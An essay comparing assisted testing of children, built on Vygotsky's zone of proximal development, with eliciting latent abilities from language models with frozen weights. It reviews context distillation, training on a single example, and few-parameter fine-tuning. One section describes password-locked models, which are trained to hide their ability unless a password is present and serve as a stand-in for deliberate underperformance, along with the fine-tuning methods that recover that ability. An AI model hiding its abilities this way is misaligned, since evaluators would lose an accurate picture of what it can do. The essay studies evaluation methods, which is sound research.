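# Revealed or Built: What Assisted Testing Shows About a Language Model with Frozen Weights

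## How tests with help are used to find hidden ability in people

Dynamic assessment is a family of testing methods in which the examiner helps the test taker and records the effect. Psychologists and speech therapists use it mostly with children, to look for latent ability, which is ability said to be present even though ordinary tests don't show it. When a child's score goes up after a hint, the examiner has to decide whether the child could already do the task and the hint removed an obstacle, or whether the hint taught the child something. Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar decision when a model fails a task and then succeeds with better instructions.

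In an ordinary intelligence test, the examiner follows a script, and any help with the problems counts as an error in the measurement. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, point out that this assumes the child fully understands the task and is in a position to do their best. Some children shrink from a first failure or from unfamiliar material, and some find the examiner daunting, so their low scores may be a poor measure of what they can do. A vocabulary test in one language is also biased against bilingual children, because their words are divided between two languages. Matrat, Delage and Kehoe (2023), in *A new dynamic word learning task to diagnose language disorder*, therefore had children learn new words from a shared storybook, so that the examiner could watch them learn instead of counting the words they already knew.

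### The zone of proximal development

The theory behind these methods comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, a posthumous translation, Vygotsky (2017) imagines two children who test at a mental age of seven, meaning that each can solve the problems a typical seven-year-old solves. The examiner then gives them harder problems and helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations. With this help, one child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds and the other gets no further than seven and a half, a gap of a year and a half that did not appear when they worked alone.

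The zone of proximal development ("proximate" in this translation) is Vygotsky's name for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance. The gap is two years for one of these children and six months for the other.

Vygotsky uses an argument about imitation to explain why success with help counts as a fact about the child and not about the helper. Animal experiments had convinced him that an animal can copy only actions it is already capable of. Children can do more with help than alone, but only up to a limit that differs from child to child. He also predicts that a child will do alone tomorrow what the child does with help today. In the better-known 1978 wording, which New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development* reproduces, the zone includes functions "that have not yet matured but are in the process of maturation".

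So far, the ability seems to be already growing in the child, and help lets an examiner see it early. But in the same essay, Vygotsky calls creating the zone the essential characteristic of teaching, and claims that good teaching starts processes of development that would never arise without it. He contrasts typing with writing. An adult who takes typing lessons draws on development that finished long ago, whereas a child who learns to write develops in new ways. So success with help might be a sign of an ability that is already there, or the first step in building it. Vygotsky did not have to choose, because he was describing growing children, in whom both can happen in the same lesson.

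### How examiners turn the zone into a test

In the simplest design, a child takes a test alone, gets help from an examiner, and then takes a test alone again. Qin and van Compernolle (2021), in *Computerized dynamic assessment of implicature comprehension in L2 Chinese*, call this the "sandwich" format and contrast it with a "cake" format, in which help is available throughout the test, like the layers of a cake. This help often comes as graduated prompts. The examiner starts with the vaguest hint and becomes more explicit only if the learner is still stuck. The assumption is that a learner who needs less explicit help is closer to doing the task alone.

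Qin and van Compernolle's test used the "cake" format, in which help is given item by item. Sixty-seven university students of Chinese had to work out what speakers meant by indirect remarks, such as mentioning a pile of work to turn down a drink. The computer recorded a score for first answers, a second score that included points won after prompts, and a "learning potential" score based on the difference. Everyone did better with help, though by very different amounts. The last part of the test used indirect opinions, which are harder to interpret than refusals because they follow fewer conventions. This part checked for transfer, the use of a newly gained ability on problems of another kind. Without such a check, an examiner cannot tell whether students have gained a broader ability or only mastered one type of question.

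A test for Italian six-year-olds gives partial credit for words repeated with help. In *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument evaluating phonological processing*, Stefanelli, Zaghini and colleagues (2026) had children repeat fifteen long, uncommon words. A child who stumbled over *ferroviario* (to do with railways) heard *ferrovia* (railway), and after another failure *ferro* (iron). Repeating the long word at once earned four points. A child who needed the shorter word but then managed the whole one got three, and one who managed only the shorter word got two. Fifteen children with a diagnosed language disorder scored well below 45 matched children, both at the first attempt and with the prompts, and the prompts changed their pronunciation little.

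It is harder to tell whether the prompts gave the examiners any new information. Among 105 typical children, scores on an established Italian test correlated at 0.74 with unaided scores and at 0.78 with prompted scores. But children also take the established test without help, so agreement with it cannot show that the prompts bring out something that unaided tests miss.

Elliott and colleagues are sceptical about the evidence for dynamic assessment in schools generally. They write that the evidence rests mainly on case studies, and that when psychologists have tried to find and train the weak mental processes behind poor schoolwork, the gains have tended not to carry over to the classroom. They also describe a problem that better data would not solve, using the example of Olivia, an invented pupil who has low scores on standard tests but a good deal of untapped potential as indicated by dynamic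 assessment. If nothing changes at her school, that potential will probably never show and the prediction will fail, even though the assessment might have been right about her.

Psychologists also disagree about whether there is a fixed ability to find. Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups*, reject the view that abilities are relatively stable attributes of a person. They argue that ability tests and school examinations both measure how far someone has got in acquiring a set of skills, and that the main constraint on people is a lack of purposeful engagement, not a capacity set in advance. They tested this idea in mathematics lessons with about 1,500 fourth-graders in Connecticut and New York City, and report that dynamic instruction tended to narrow the achievement gap between minority pupils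 and others. They still write that dynamic tests "reveal" expertise that conventional tests do not, so using that word evidently doesn't require believing in a fixed ability.

### Revealing and building

Suppose two children fail the same puzzle, a grid of shapes with one shape missing. One of them misheard the instructions and has been picking the shape she likes best. The examiner explains again that the shape has to complete the pattern, and the girl then solves this puzzle and the next nine. The other child understood the instructions but doesn't know how to look for a pattern. The examiner teaches him to compare the shapes along each row and then down each column, and works through three examples with him, after which he also solves ten puzzles.

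The two children's scores match both before and after the examiner's help, yet most people would say that only the girl could already do such puzzles. Revealing means raising performance by giving a learner access to an ability they already had, as the examiner did for the girl. Researchers who work on language models usually call this elicitation. Building means raising performance by supplying an ability the learner lacked, as the examiner did for the boy. Researchers call this teaching or capability creation when the learner is a model.

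The cases differ in the content of the help. The girl heard only what counted as a solution, not how to find one. Real cases are seldom so clear. *Memory Strategies in Learning* (Brown and Campione, 1977) reviews experiments on children who have to memorise lists. Adults tend to rehearse such a list by repeating the items, but young children mostly do not. John Flavell, a developmental psychologist, had proposed in 1970 that this difficulty could take two forms. A child with a "production deficiency" does not think of rehearsing, but does so when told and then remembers more. A child with a "mediation deficiency" rehearses when told but remembers no better.

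The early training studies pointed mostly to production deficiencies. After a little instruction, children began rehearsing and their recall improved. The instruction seems to have revealed an ability, since the children could evidently already repeat words to themselves. But a child who had never thought of rehearsing until an adult suggested it was given a method, much like the boy with his rows and columns. Flavell's distinction settles whether a strategy helps a child who uses it, but leaves open whether the instruction uncovered an ability or added one.

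Researchers can retest the child later without help to see whether the help built a new ability, but the result is weak evidence. The reasoning is that a method the child has acquired should last, while a hint that only helped with one problem should leave no benefit. Brown and Campione made durability one of three criteria for successful training, along with improvement on the task and transfer to similar tasks. Their review also shows that after brief instruction, many children dropped the strategy as soon as nobody told them to use it, although they had just shown that they could. With longer training, the habit could last for months or even years. Whether a child keeps a strategy thus depends partly on the length of the training and on the child's age, with the youngest giving it up most readily.

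A revealed ability may also persist. The girl who misheard the instructions will probably still understand them next week, and her score will stay up just as the boy's does. So even in people, retention is only partial evidence that help built a new ability. It shows that some change in the child outlasted the session, but that change may be a new skill, a better grasp of what the examiner wants, or simply less fear of the test. Stefanelli and colleagues take improvement during an assessment as a sign that change is possible, but hold that stable acquisition needs intensive teaching afterwards.

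### Four assumptions behind the inference

Retention still counts for something, because four things are true of every human learner. Psychologists seldom need to state them.

The same child takes both tests, so the examiner can subtract the first score from the second and treat the difference as a change in that child. If the child's sister took the second test, the difference would not measure a change in either child.

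Help during a test can change the learner, and so can taking the test without help. In a 1984 meta-analysis cited by te Nijenhuis (2007), which pooled many earlier studies, practice raised scores on intelligence tests by 0.25 standard deviations and additional coaching raised them by 0.51. These gains are roughly four and eight points on the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. A retest score therefore reflects the effect of the first test as well as the effect of the help.

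Children forget, but an examiner cannot return a child to the exact state they were in before a lesson. This is a good reason to start with the vaguest prompt, because once a child has seen the full solution, nobody can find out whether a hint would have been enough.

Finally, a learner can follow only one course of help. Once the girl has heard the instructions again, researchers cannot return her to her earlier state and give her the lesson on rows and columns instead. They therefore compare groups. Sternberg and colleagues, for example, assigned whole schools to seven combinations of teaching and testing. Such a comparison gives the average difference between groups, but it does not show how any one pupil would have done with different help.

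Together, these facts form a single history for each learner. If a child still does better after the help has stopped, a psychologist has reason to think the change is in the child, even if it is unclear what changed.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. In the first and largest stage of training, developers run the program over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The result is a base model, which has had no later training for particular behaviour, such as answering questions politely. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further and changing its weights. They can fine-tune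 from demonstrations, making sample answers more probable. They can also fine-tune from rewards, where a person or another program scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any time.

People who use the finished model normally don't change its weights, which are then called frozen. The context varies. It is the text available to the model in one session, including the user's instructions, any examples, and the model's earlier output. The program uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on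 the next.

In-context help is any assistance that a person places in the context, such as a hint, worked examples or a whole reference book. It can change the answer a great deal without changing any weights. A new session without that text starts from the same weights, and a tester can run many copies of one checkpoint side by side with different help for each. The four assumptions therefore need to be re-examined before anyone applies them to a model.

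## Why lasting change no longer separates revealed from built ability

Psychologists who study learning usually count an effect of practice as learning only if it has some permanence or outlasts the conditions that produced it (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992). They therefore often wait a few hours or days before the final test. As *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains for the teaching of physical skills, the temporary effects of practice wear off during the wait, so the final score reflects only the lasting ones.

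Waiting before retesting a person is useful because different changes in a person fade at different speeds. Nothing in a language model fades this way. The context disappears all at once when a session ends, whether it held a one-line reminder or a textbook, and a change to the weights lasts as long as somebody keeps the file.

### The four assumptions applied to a model

An examiner who tests a child twice knows that the same child took both tests. A tester who keeps a checkpoint can be even surer that the same model took both, because the weights are identical. This is less certain for models that a company offers only online. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, warns that the company may update or withdraw such a model, and advises researchers to report the date of each experiment. Fine-tuning between tests removes the guarantee because it changes the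 weights. The tester can still subtract one score from the other, but the result is a difference between two models, both of which still exist.

The next assumption was that both getting help and taking a test without help can change a learner. In people, some of the gain from taking a test is still noticeable years later, according to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes of this gain: the ability grows, irrelevant influences on the score shrink, or people pick up tricks that work only on that test. With frozen weights, none of these changes can carry over to a new session.

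Within a session, however, earlier questions and answers stay in the context and can affect later answers. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Machine Psychology* as learning from context without any update to the weights. A tester who wants an unpractised model therefore has to open a new session for every question. Even a new session doesn't remove any practice from before the experiment, because it starts from the trained weights, and Ivanova points out that the training data may have included the test questions.

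A tester can also undo a model's lesson, which an examiner can't do with a child. The tester opens a new session or, after fine-tuning, goes back to the checkpoint saved beforehand. Some products also keep notes outside the weights, and the tester has to clear those too. Finally, a tester can start several copies of a checkpoint and help each one differently. A model therefore doesn't have the single history that made lasting improvement informative about a child.

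### What retention measures in a model

In an invented example, a person solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 80% with help. A week later, the same person solves 75% of similar problems alone. The help added 40 percentage points and 35 of them remain, so the person has kept 87.5% of the gain. A psychologist would conclude that something in the person has changed.

Now suppose a language model also scores 40% alone and 80% with help in its context. In a fresh session without the help, it scores 40% again, apart from chance variation, so the retained gain is zero. The gain would be zero whether the help only explained what counted as a solution, as the examiner did for the girl who misheard the instructions, or taught a method, as with the boy and the rows and columns. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that users of a model with fixed weights have to supply the same knowledge again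 with every query.

If developers instead fine-tune the model until it scores 80% without help, it will still score about 80% next week. It keeps the whole gain, again whether the training clarified the task or taught a method. Retention therefore depends on whether the help came through the context or the weights, not on whether it revealed an ability or built one.

Researchers can give a model the same help through its context or through its weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with context distillation. One copy of a model, the teacher, has a useful prompt in its context. Another copy, the student, works without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. In one experiment, a small model from Meta's Llama family had to classify texts for safety. It scored 30.7% alone, 69.5% with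 a prompt written for the task, and 83.3% without the prompt after standard context distillation. If retention were the test, the same instructions would have revealed an ability when they were in the context and built one when they were trained into the weights.

The comparison is imperfect because training evidently did more than move the prompt's effect into the weights. The distilled model did better than the prompted one, and some of the extra gain may have come from its practice on other questions from the same data sets. This doesn't affect the main point, since only the benefit of training lasted beyond the session.

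The line between the two channels can also depend on what the user finds convenient. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a second network that reads a document and, in less than a second, produces a small set of numbers to add to a model's frozen weights. With these numbers added and the document removed, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got on a reading test when given the document. The user can leave the numbers in place so that the help lasts, or subtract them to restore the original model.

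Further training could replace forgetting in the retention test, but the result would depend on the tester's choices. New training often damages earlier abilities, so developers could train the improved model on unrelated material and see which gains survive. Whether a gain survived would depend on how strongly the new material interfered with it, so a tester could change the verdict by choosing different material or training for longer. The psychologist who waits a week before retesting a child doesn't choose what the child forgets.

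### Lasting change and the amount of information supplied

Any difference between help that reveals an ability and help that builds one should depend more on the content of the help than on whether the gain lasts. One rough measure of content is how much information about the task the help supplies. The table shows that this amount can vary independently of whether the gain lasts.

| | Little information about the task | Much information about the task |
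|---|---|---|
| **Gain ends with the session** | A hint about the format of the answer | A grammar book in the prompt |
| **Gain lasts** | One training example that unlocks a skill | Training on thousands of new facts |

A format hint helps when a model solves a problem but writes the answer where the scoring program doesn't look for it. The hint contains nothing about how to solve the problem, and its benefit ends with the session. The benefit of a grammar book for a language that hardly appears in the training data also ends with the session, even though the book contains a great deal about how to translate the language. Training on thousands of new facts, such as the specifications of a company's latest products, supplies just as much information but changes the weights, so its effect lasts beyond the session.

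Surprisingly, a model can make a lasting gain from very little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rewards to fine-tune a small mathematical model on only one problem per training run. One of these problems raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems that included it. Almost every other problem they tried alone improved the score by at least 30%, including one about the wind pressure on a sail. The model could nearly solve the sail problem before training. It usually got everything right up to the last step, the cube root of 2,048, and in 57.8% of 128 attempts it answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key.

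Such a problem seems unlikely to have taught the model much of the mathematics in the test. Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence that base models already have considerable reasoning ability. They also report that with some training examples, the gain may come mainly from correcting the format of the answers, which also accounts for a large part of the gain from the full set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later reported that one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

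Wang and colleagues' model received very little information from outside, but its training took a lot of computation. At each of 1,400 steps, the model produced 1,024 answers to the same problem, for a total of more than 1.4 million. A program marked every answer against the single one in the key.

A tester can use retention to place a case in a row of the table, but each row contains both kinds of help. The columns match the distinction between revealing and building more closely, though not exactly. The examiner could have used one short sentence to tell the boy to compare the shapes along each row and column, and that sentence would still have given him a method he lacked.

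### Copies as parallel test subjects

Testers cannot use retention as evidence when the weights are frozen, but they can run an experiment that psychologists cannot, because psychologists have to compare groups of different children. A tester can give the same question to identical copies of a checkpoint, offering one copy no help and each of the others a different kind. The copies have had no practice on the question and cannot tire. No copy has seen the help another received, so the order of the tests doesn't matter.

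Suppose a model fails a question without help. One copy gets a vague hint, another gets a worked example and a third gets the full method. A fourth gets an irrelevant text of the same length, to check whether any extra text would have helped. The tester can try all the prompts at once, each on a separate copy, to find the least explicit help that works for each question, whereas an examiner giving graduated prompts to a child has to start with the vaguest.

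However, a thousand copies of a model are all the same learner, so testing them provides evidence about only one checkpoint and can't support general conclusions the way testing a thousand children can. Ivanova cautions that results for one model may not hold for others. She also warns that because a model can answer so many questions, researchers may be tempted to use thousands of automatically generated ones without checking their quality.

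### The chance variation that remains

Because of sampling, the same hint may succeed with one copy of a model and fail with an identical copy, so a fair comparison needs many attempts under each condition. Hagendorff and colleagues note that researchers can make results repeatable by turning off the randomness or by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. But the repeated result may be unusual, and the choice of seed can introduce its own bias.

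Results also vary with the help the tester chooses. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers a good deal, and the order of the examples can matter because models tend to rely more on text near the end of the prompt. If one hint fails, another with the same content might have worked, so Hagendorff and colleagues recommend testing many versions of each task.

With fine-tuning, chance also affects the weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the seed, which determined the order of the data and some of the starting values. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The weakest left out the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, against 10% and 3% for the others. A researcher who had trained only one model per recipe could easily have mistaken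 this chance difference for an effect of the training data.

This 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference between recipes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to explain. They calculated that reliably detecting even their largest effect would take about 11 training runs per recipe, which was more than they could run. Other tasks are less sensitive to the seed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was over four points on one language task and about a quarter of a point on another.

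### A zone of proximal development for models

Cui and Sachan (2025) applied Vygotsky's concept directly to language models in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*. They tested eight of Meta's Llama models, which had between 7 and 70 billion weights. Half were base models and half had further training to follow instructions. The models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection and judged whether short texts from the EZStance collection were for, against or neutral towards something.

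Each model answered each question twice, once without help and once after eight demonstrations, which were similar questions with their answers. Cui and Sachan then sorted the questions into three zones for each model. Questions the model answers acceptably without help belong to its prior knowledge. Questions where demonstrations raise its score from below a fixed threshold to above it belong to its zone of proximal development. Questions it fails either way are out of reach.

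The boundary depends on how good the demonstrations are, so Cui and Sachan searched for the best ones. For each question, a program collected candidates, most of them similar to the question or its answer. It then added them one at a time, each time picking the one that most raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The method therefore requires having the correct answer in advance. Cui and Sachan regard the resulting zone as a lower bound, since better demonstrations might exist.

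Using the correct answer could also make the zone too large, especially for EZStance, which has only three possible answers. Hagendorff and colleagues note that models tend to give labels that appear often in a prompt's examples. If the program picks several texts labelled "against" for a question whose answer is "against", the model may give the right answer without reading the text any better.

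With the chosen demonstrations, an 8-billion-weight model came close to the two 70-billion-weight models in mathematics. A practical method that picks demonstrations by similarity, without access to the answer, did about 20% worse on average across the two tasks. It also led some models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without help. These losses reached 14% of accuracy on the mathematics problems and 18% on the stance task, and for one of the largest models they outweighed the gains. Cui and Sachan count the questions lost this way as prior knowledge because they are interested in what the best help can do.

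The zones also differed between models. Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models' zones by dividing the number of shared questions by the size of the smaller zone. For mathematics, the average overlap was 0.84 for questions the models could solve alone and 0.58 for those they could solve only with demonstrations. Whether a question is solvable with help therefore depends on more than its difficulty.

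Cui and Sachan depart most from Vygotsky by not retesting the models without help. Vygotsky used his zone to compare what a child can do alone and with help, and to predict that the child would soon do alone what now takes help. Cui and Sachan keep only the comparison. A retest would add nothing, because a frozen model in a new session without demonstrations is the same as it was before it saw them. In the preprint's abstract, they compared performance "before and after" the demonstrations. They wrote "in different settings" in the published abstract, which suits a model better because either test could come first.

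When Cui and Sachan fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems, it most easily fit those it could already solve, followed by those it could solve only with demonstrations, and then those it could not solve even with demonstrations. Success with help in the context therefore gave some indication of what the model would learn easily if its weights changed. The children Vygotsky described moved from assisted to independent success as they grew up, whereas a model needs someone to decide to train it and choose the training data.

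## The view that latent ability is a fixed property of the weights

A frozen checkpoint stays the same between tests, so it is natural to think of a latent ability as something already in the weights. On this view, a given set of weights has the ability to do long division to some degree or not at all, and that was fixed when training stopped. The view treats hints, worked examples and fine-tuning as ways to measure the ability, which may be accurate or inaccurate but don't determine how much of it the weights hold.

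The view that latent ability is fixed fits models with frozen weights better than it fits people. Sternberg and colleagues rejected fixed abilities in people, who are always at some stage of acquiring a skill, whereas frozen weights do not change.

Fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure, so the tester trains a copy and keeps the original. Geologists do something similar when they dissolve a chip of rock in acid to learn which metals the rock contains. The acid destroys the chip, but the metals they find came from the rock. If the acid contained iron, however, they would find iron in every rock. A tester likewise has to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning supplied the ability it appears to reveal.

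Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means for information to be in the weights without mentioning any instrument. They study unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the year had been 1949 and developers had trained the model on texts with that date, would the weights after unlearning have differed in some predictable way? If so, the answer is still in them. The unlearning has removed the answer completely if and only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer (1948 or 1949), θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

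This definition is exact, but it doesn't quite capture an ability. It applies to facts that nobody could guess, and a skill such as long division has no alternative answer to compare with. It also counts information the model can't use. If the weights were scrambled in a reversible way that would take centuries of computing to undo, the mutual information would be unchanged, although the model could no longer answer anything. The definition also depends on how the weights would have turned out under a different history, so it strictly describes the procedure that produced them, not a single file. Anyone who defends the view for abilities therefore needs evidence that the weights hold something the model can use.

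### Password-locked models

Ordinary test scores can't provide this evidence, because a model with a latent ability can behave exactly like a model without it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which proposes a measure, in bits, of what fine-tuning adds. It would help to have a model that fails a task even though the researchers know it has the ability.

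Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models on purpose. They fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For programming, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights and took the weak answers from Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The locked model wrote bad code unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to restore the good code by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

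They did this for programming, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. On the tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

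The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it got. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked model on the weak model's answers, and its score rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers contained nothing better to copy, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the strong behaviour that the password unlocks.

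The most useful results for the fixed-property view come from testing models on subjects their training did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as one branch of mathematics, and tested them on others. Scores usually rose about as much as they did after training on all areas, although this varied by subject on MMLU. Training on one area also raised scores in others when each area had its own password. A solved problem in one subject can hardly teach a model the facts of another, so these gains are hard to explain unless the ability was already in the weights.

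They also tried training on rewards without demonstrations. In this method, called expert iteration, the locked model produced 640 answers per round, a program picked the best 64, and further training made similar answers more likely. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code, if the locked model's answers were good enough to begin with. It did worse in mathematics with Pythia-1B as the weak model, because correct solutions were too rare to reinforce, and when a model was locked to produce random tokens, there was nothing to reinforce.

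Someone who had only the reward method would have concluded that the locked model couldn't do competition mathematics. Greenblatt and colleagues knew otherwise, so they could call the result an error of the method. A false negative like this is hard to describe without assuming that the method missed a fact about the model.

But a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small, 18-million-weight models from scratch to apply simple functions one after another. Models locked from the beginning took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not many. A second difference from natural cases is harder to eliminate. For most tasks, the strong answers came from another copy of the same starting model, fine-tuned to do the task well. The locked model learned to imitate these answers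 when it got the password, so its hidden ability may have been easier to bring out than one that nobody deliberately trained in.

### Hidden abilities in an image generator

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a hidden ability that nobody had locked. They trained diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, on small images of circles. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. A model can draw a small blue circle only if it has learned to vary colour and size separately.

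Park and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and tried three ways of getting each one to produce a picture of a small blue circle. The first was an ordinary request. The second was a latent intervention, which added or subtracted the part of the model's internal representation that stands for a property such as blue. The third, called overprompting, exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by replacing a weak blue with a stronger one. A separate network, trained to recognise colour and size, classified the pictures.

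In some of the five training runs, ordinary requests worked almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but in others they never did. Latent interventions and overprompting started working at about 6,000 steps in all five runs. So for about 2,000 steps, and in some runs for the rest of training, the model could draw small blue circles but didn't when asked in the normal way.

Park and colleagues took the component of a finished model that processes the request and put it into earlier checkpoints of the same run. With this component, the checkpoints responded to ordinary requests as the finished model did, starting from about the point in training where the other two methods had begun to work. Apparently the model first learned to draw the circle and only later learned to connect the request with the drawing. However, the added component had received more training than the rest of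 the checkpoint, so it may have supplied some of the ability.

The gap can be much longer with real photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model on pictures of celebrities. Latent interventions could make it produce women wearing hats from about 500,000 training steps, but it still had not produced them on request by 2 million.

Park and colleagues conclude that a model acquires such an ability suddenly, and that no method of prompting can bring it out before then. Their experiments support the second claim only for the methods they tried. The two successful methods both strengthen the signal for colour, so it isn't very surprising that they began to work at the same time.

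*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests what such a sudden change might consist of in a language model. It follows Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starting points for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned certain attention patterns, which determine how strongly each earlier token affects how the model processes the current one. If an ability depends on such a pattern, researchers can look for the pattern directly, without first finding the right hint.

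### Recovering performance with a few trained numbers

Fine-tuning usually changes billions of weights, so the trained model could in principle have stored a great deal of new material. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, limits this possibility by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a score from 40% to 80%, these results would correspond to scores of up to 60% in the first case and 78% in the second.

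The recovered share followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. The argument for the fixed-property view is that a hundred parameters can't hold a mathematics course, so most of what the better answers require must be in the weights that training didn't change.

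Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. Their 13 numbers take up 26 bytes of memory, as much as the letters of the alphabet in plain text. The numbers don't replace 13 individual weights. For each table of weights W that it adjusts, the method computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself, the P's are fixed random tables, and training changes only the v's. Different parts of the model can share the same v's. A few numbers can therefore shift a very large number of weights, but mainly by recombining directions that W already contains.

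Morris and colleagues used reward training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to improve a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Training 13 parameters raised its score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six collections. Its average score was 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

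Some of this gain may have little to do with mathematics. Without any training, the same Qwen model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment but 88.2% in the comparison on six collections, which takes its unaided scores from an earlier study. This 12-point difference is presumably due to how the model was prompted or marked, and it is nearly as large as the 15-point gain from training. Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge was already stored and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

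The small number of parameters doesn't prove this theory by itself, since a short message can also supply a method, as with the boy and the puzzles. The differences between models are better evidence. A Llama model barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, while a Qwen model gained about five points with only one. Larger models also needed fewer parameters than smaller ones to come within 5% of their best scores. If the trained parameters carried the ability, they should help every model about equally, and even a network with random weights. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its first training, so its weights could partly hold a memory of such problems.

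### Whether the password defines the hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues know that a locked model can write good code because it does so when the password is in the prompt. But adding a password is itself an intervention, and their informal definition of having an ability also depends on prompting. A model has an ability if it shows it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. The definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning.

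The experiment therefore depends on a relation between the weights and a set of prompts. Suppose someone trains a locked model further, until neither the password nor any other reasonable prompt gets it to write good code. One demonstration might still make it write good code again. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, this model no longer has the ability, but a defender of the fixed-property view would say the ability is still in the weights. Their experiments can't decide between the two views, because the password brings out the known ability in each locked model.

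The defender can reply that the password only provides evidence of the ability. It contains nothing about programming, so the quality of the code must come from the weights. The experimenters also know how they trained the model, and fine-tuning without the password leads to nearly the same score. But nobody has yet observed the ability to write code except by getting a model to write some. The defender's case therefore depends heavily on whether quite different interventions lead to the same result.

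### The argument from agreement

When a hint, a demonstration and a change to a model's internal activity all bring out the same ability, the best explanation is a common cause in the weights. The same reasoning applies to two thermometers that work in different ways. A mercury thermometer works because a liquid expands, and an electronic one because a metal conducts less well when it is warm. If both show 39 degrees in the same bath, the water is probably at 39 degrees, because otherwise their agreement would be a strange coincidence.

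This works only if the interventions don't supply the ability themselves. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that could fail this condition. The method finds a shift in internal activity that produces, for example, step-by-step reasoning in one Qwen model, converts the shift to fit a Qwen model of another size, and adds it to that model without retraining. If the second model improves, its weights may already have held the ability, or the shift may have supplied part of it.

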